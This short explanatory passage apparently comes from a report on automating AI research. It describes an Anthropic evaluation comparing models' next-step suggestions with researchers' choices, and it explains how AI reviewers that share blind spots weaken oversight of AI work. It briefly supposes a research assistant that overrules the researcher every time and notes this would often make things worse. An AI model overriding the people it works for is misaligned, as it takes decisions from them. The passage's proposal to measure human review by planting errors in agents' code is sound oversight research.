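Choosing what to try next may be harder to automate. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done. Claude, given information about how each session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In 127 other moments, chosen because the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. A research assistant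 would therefore be valuable if it could recognize when a researcher was going wrong, but would often make things worse if it overruled the researcher every time.

AI models that review AI work may also miss the same mistakes as each other, a problem that adding a human reviewer reduces. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of a writer's mistakes, and do so independently, only 9 percent get past both. If the reviewers are copies of the same model and miss exactly the same mistakes, 30 percent still get through. With real reviewers, the share will be somewhere in between, and the overlap is probably larger between two versions of Claude than between Claude and an experienced engineer.

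The amount of human review a laboratory needs depends on which mistakes people catch that AI reviewers miss. A laboratory could measure this by planting known errors in agents' code and comparing what an AI reviewer catches alone with what the same reviewer and a person catch together. It would have to repeat the test for each new generation of models, and the person might add less each time.
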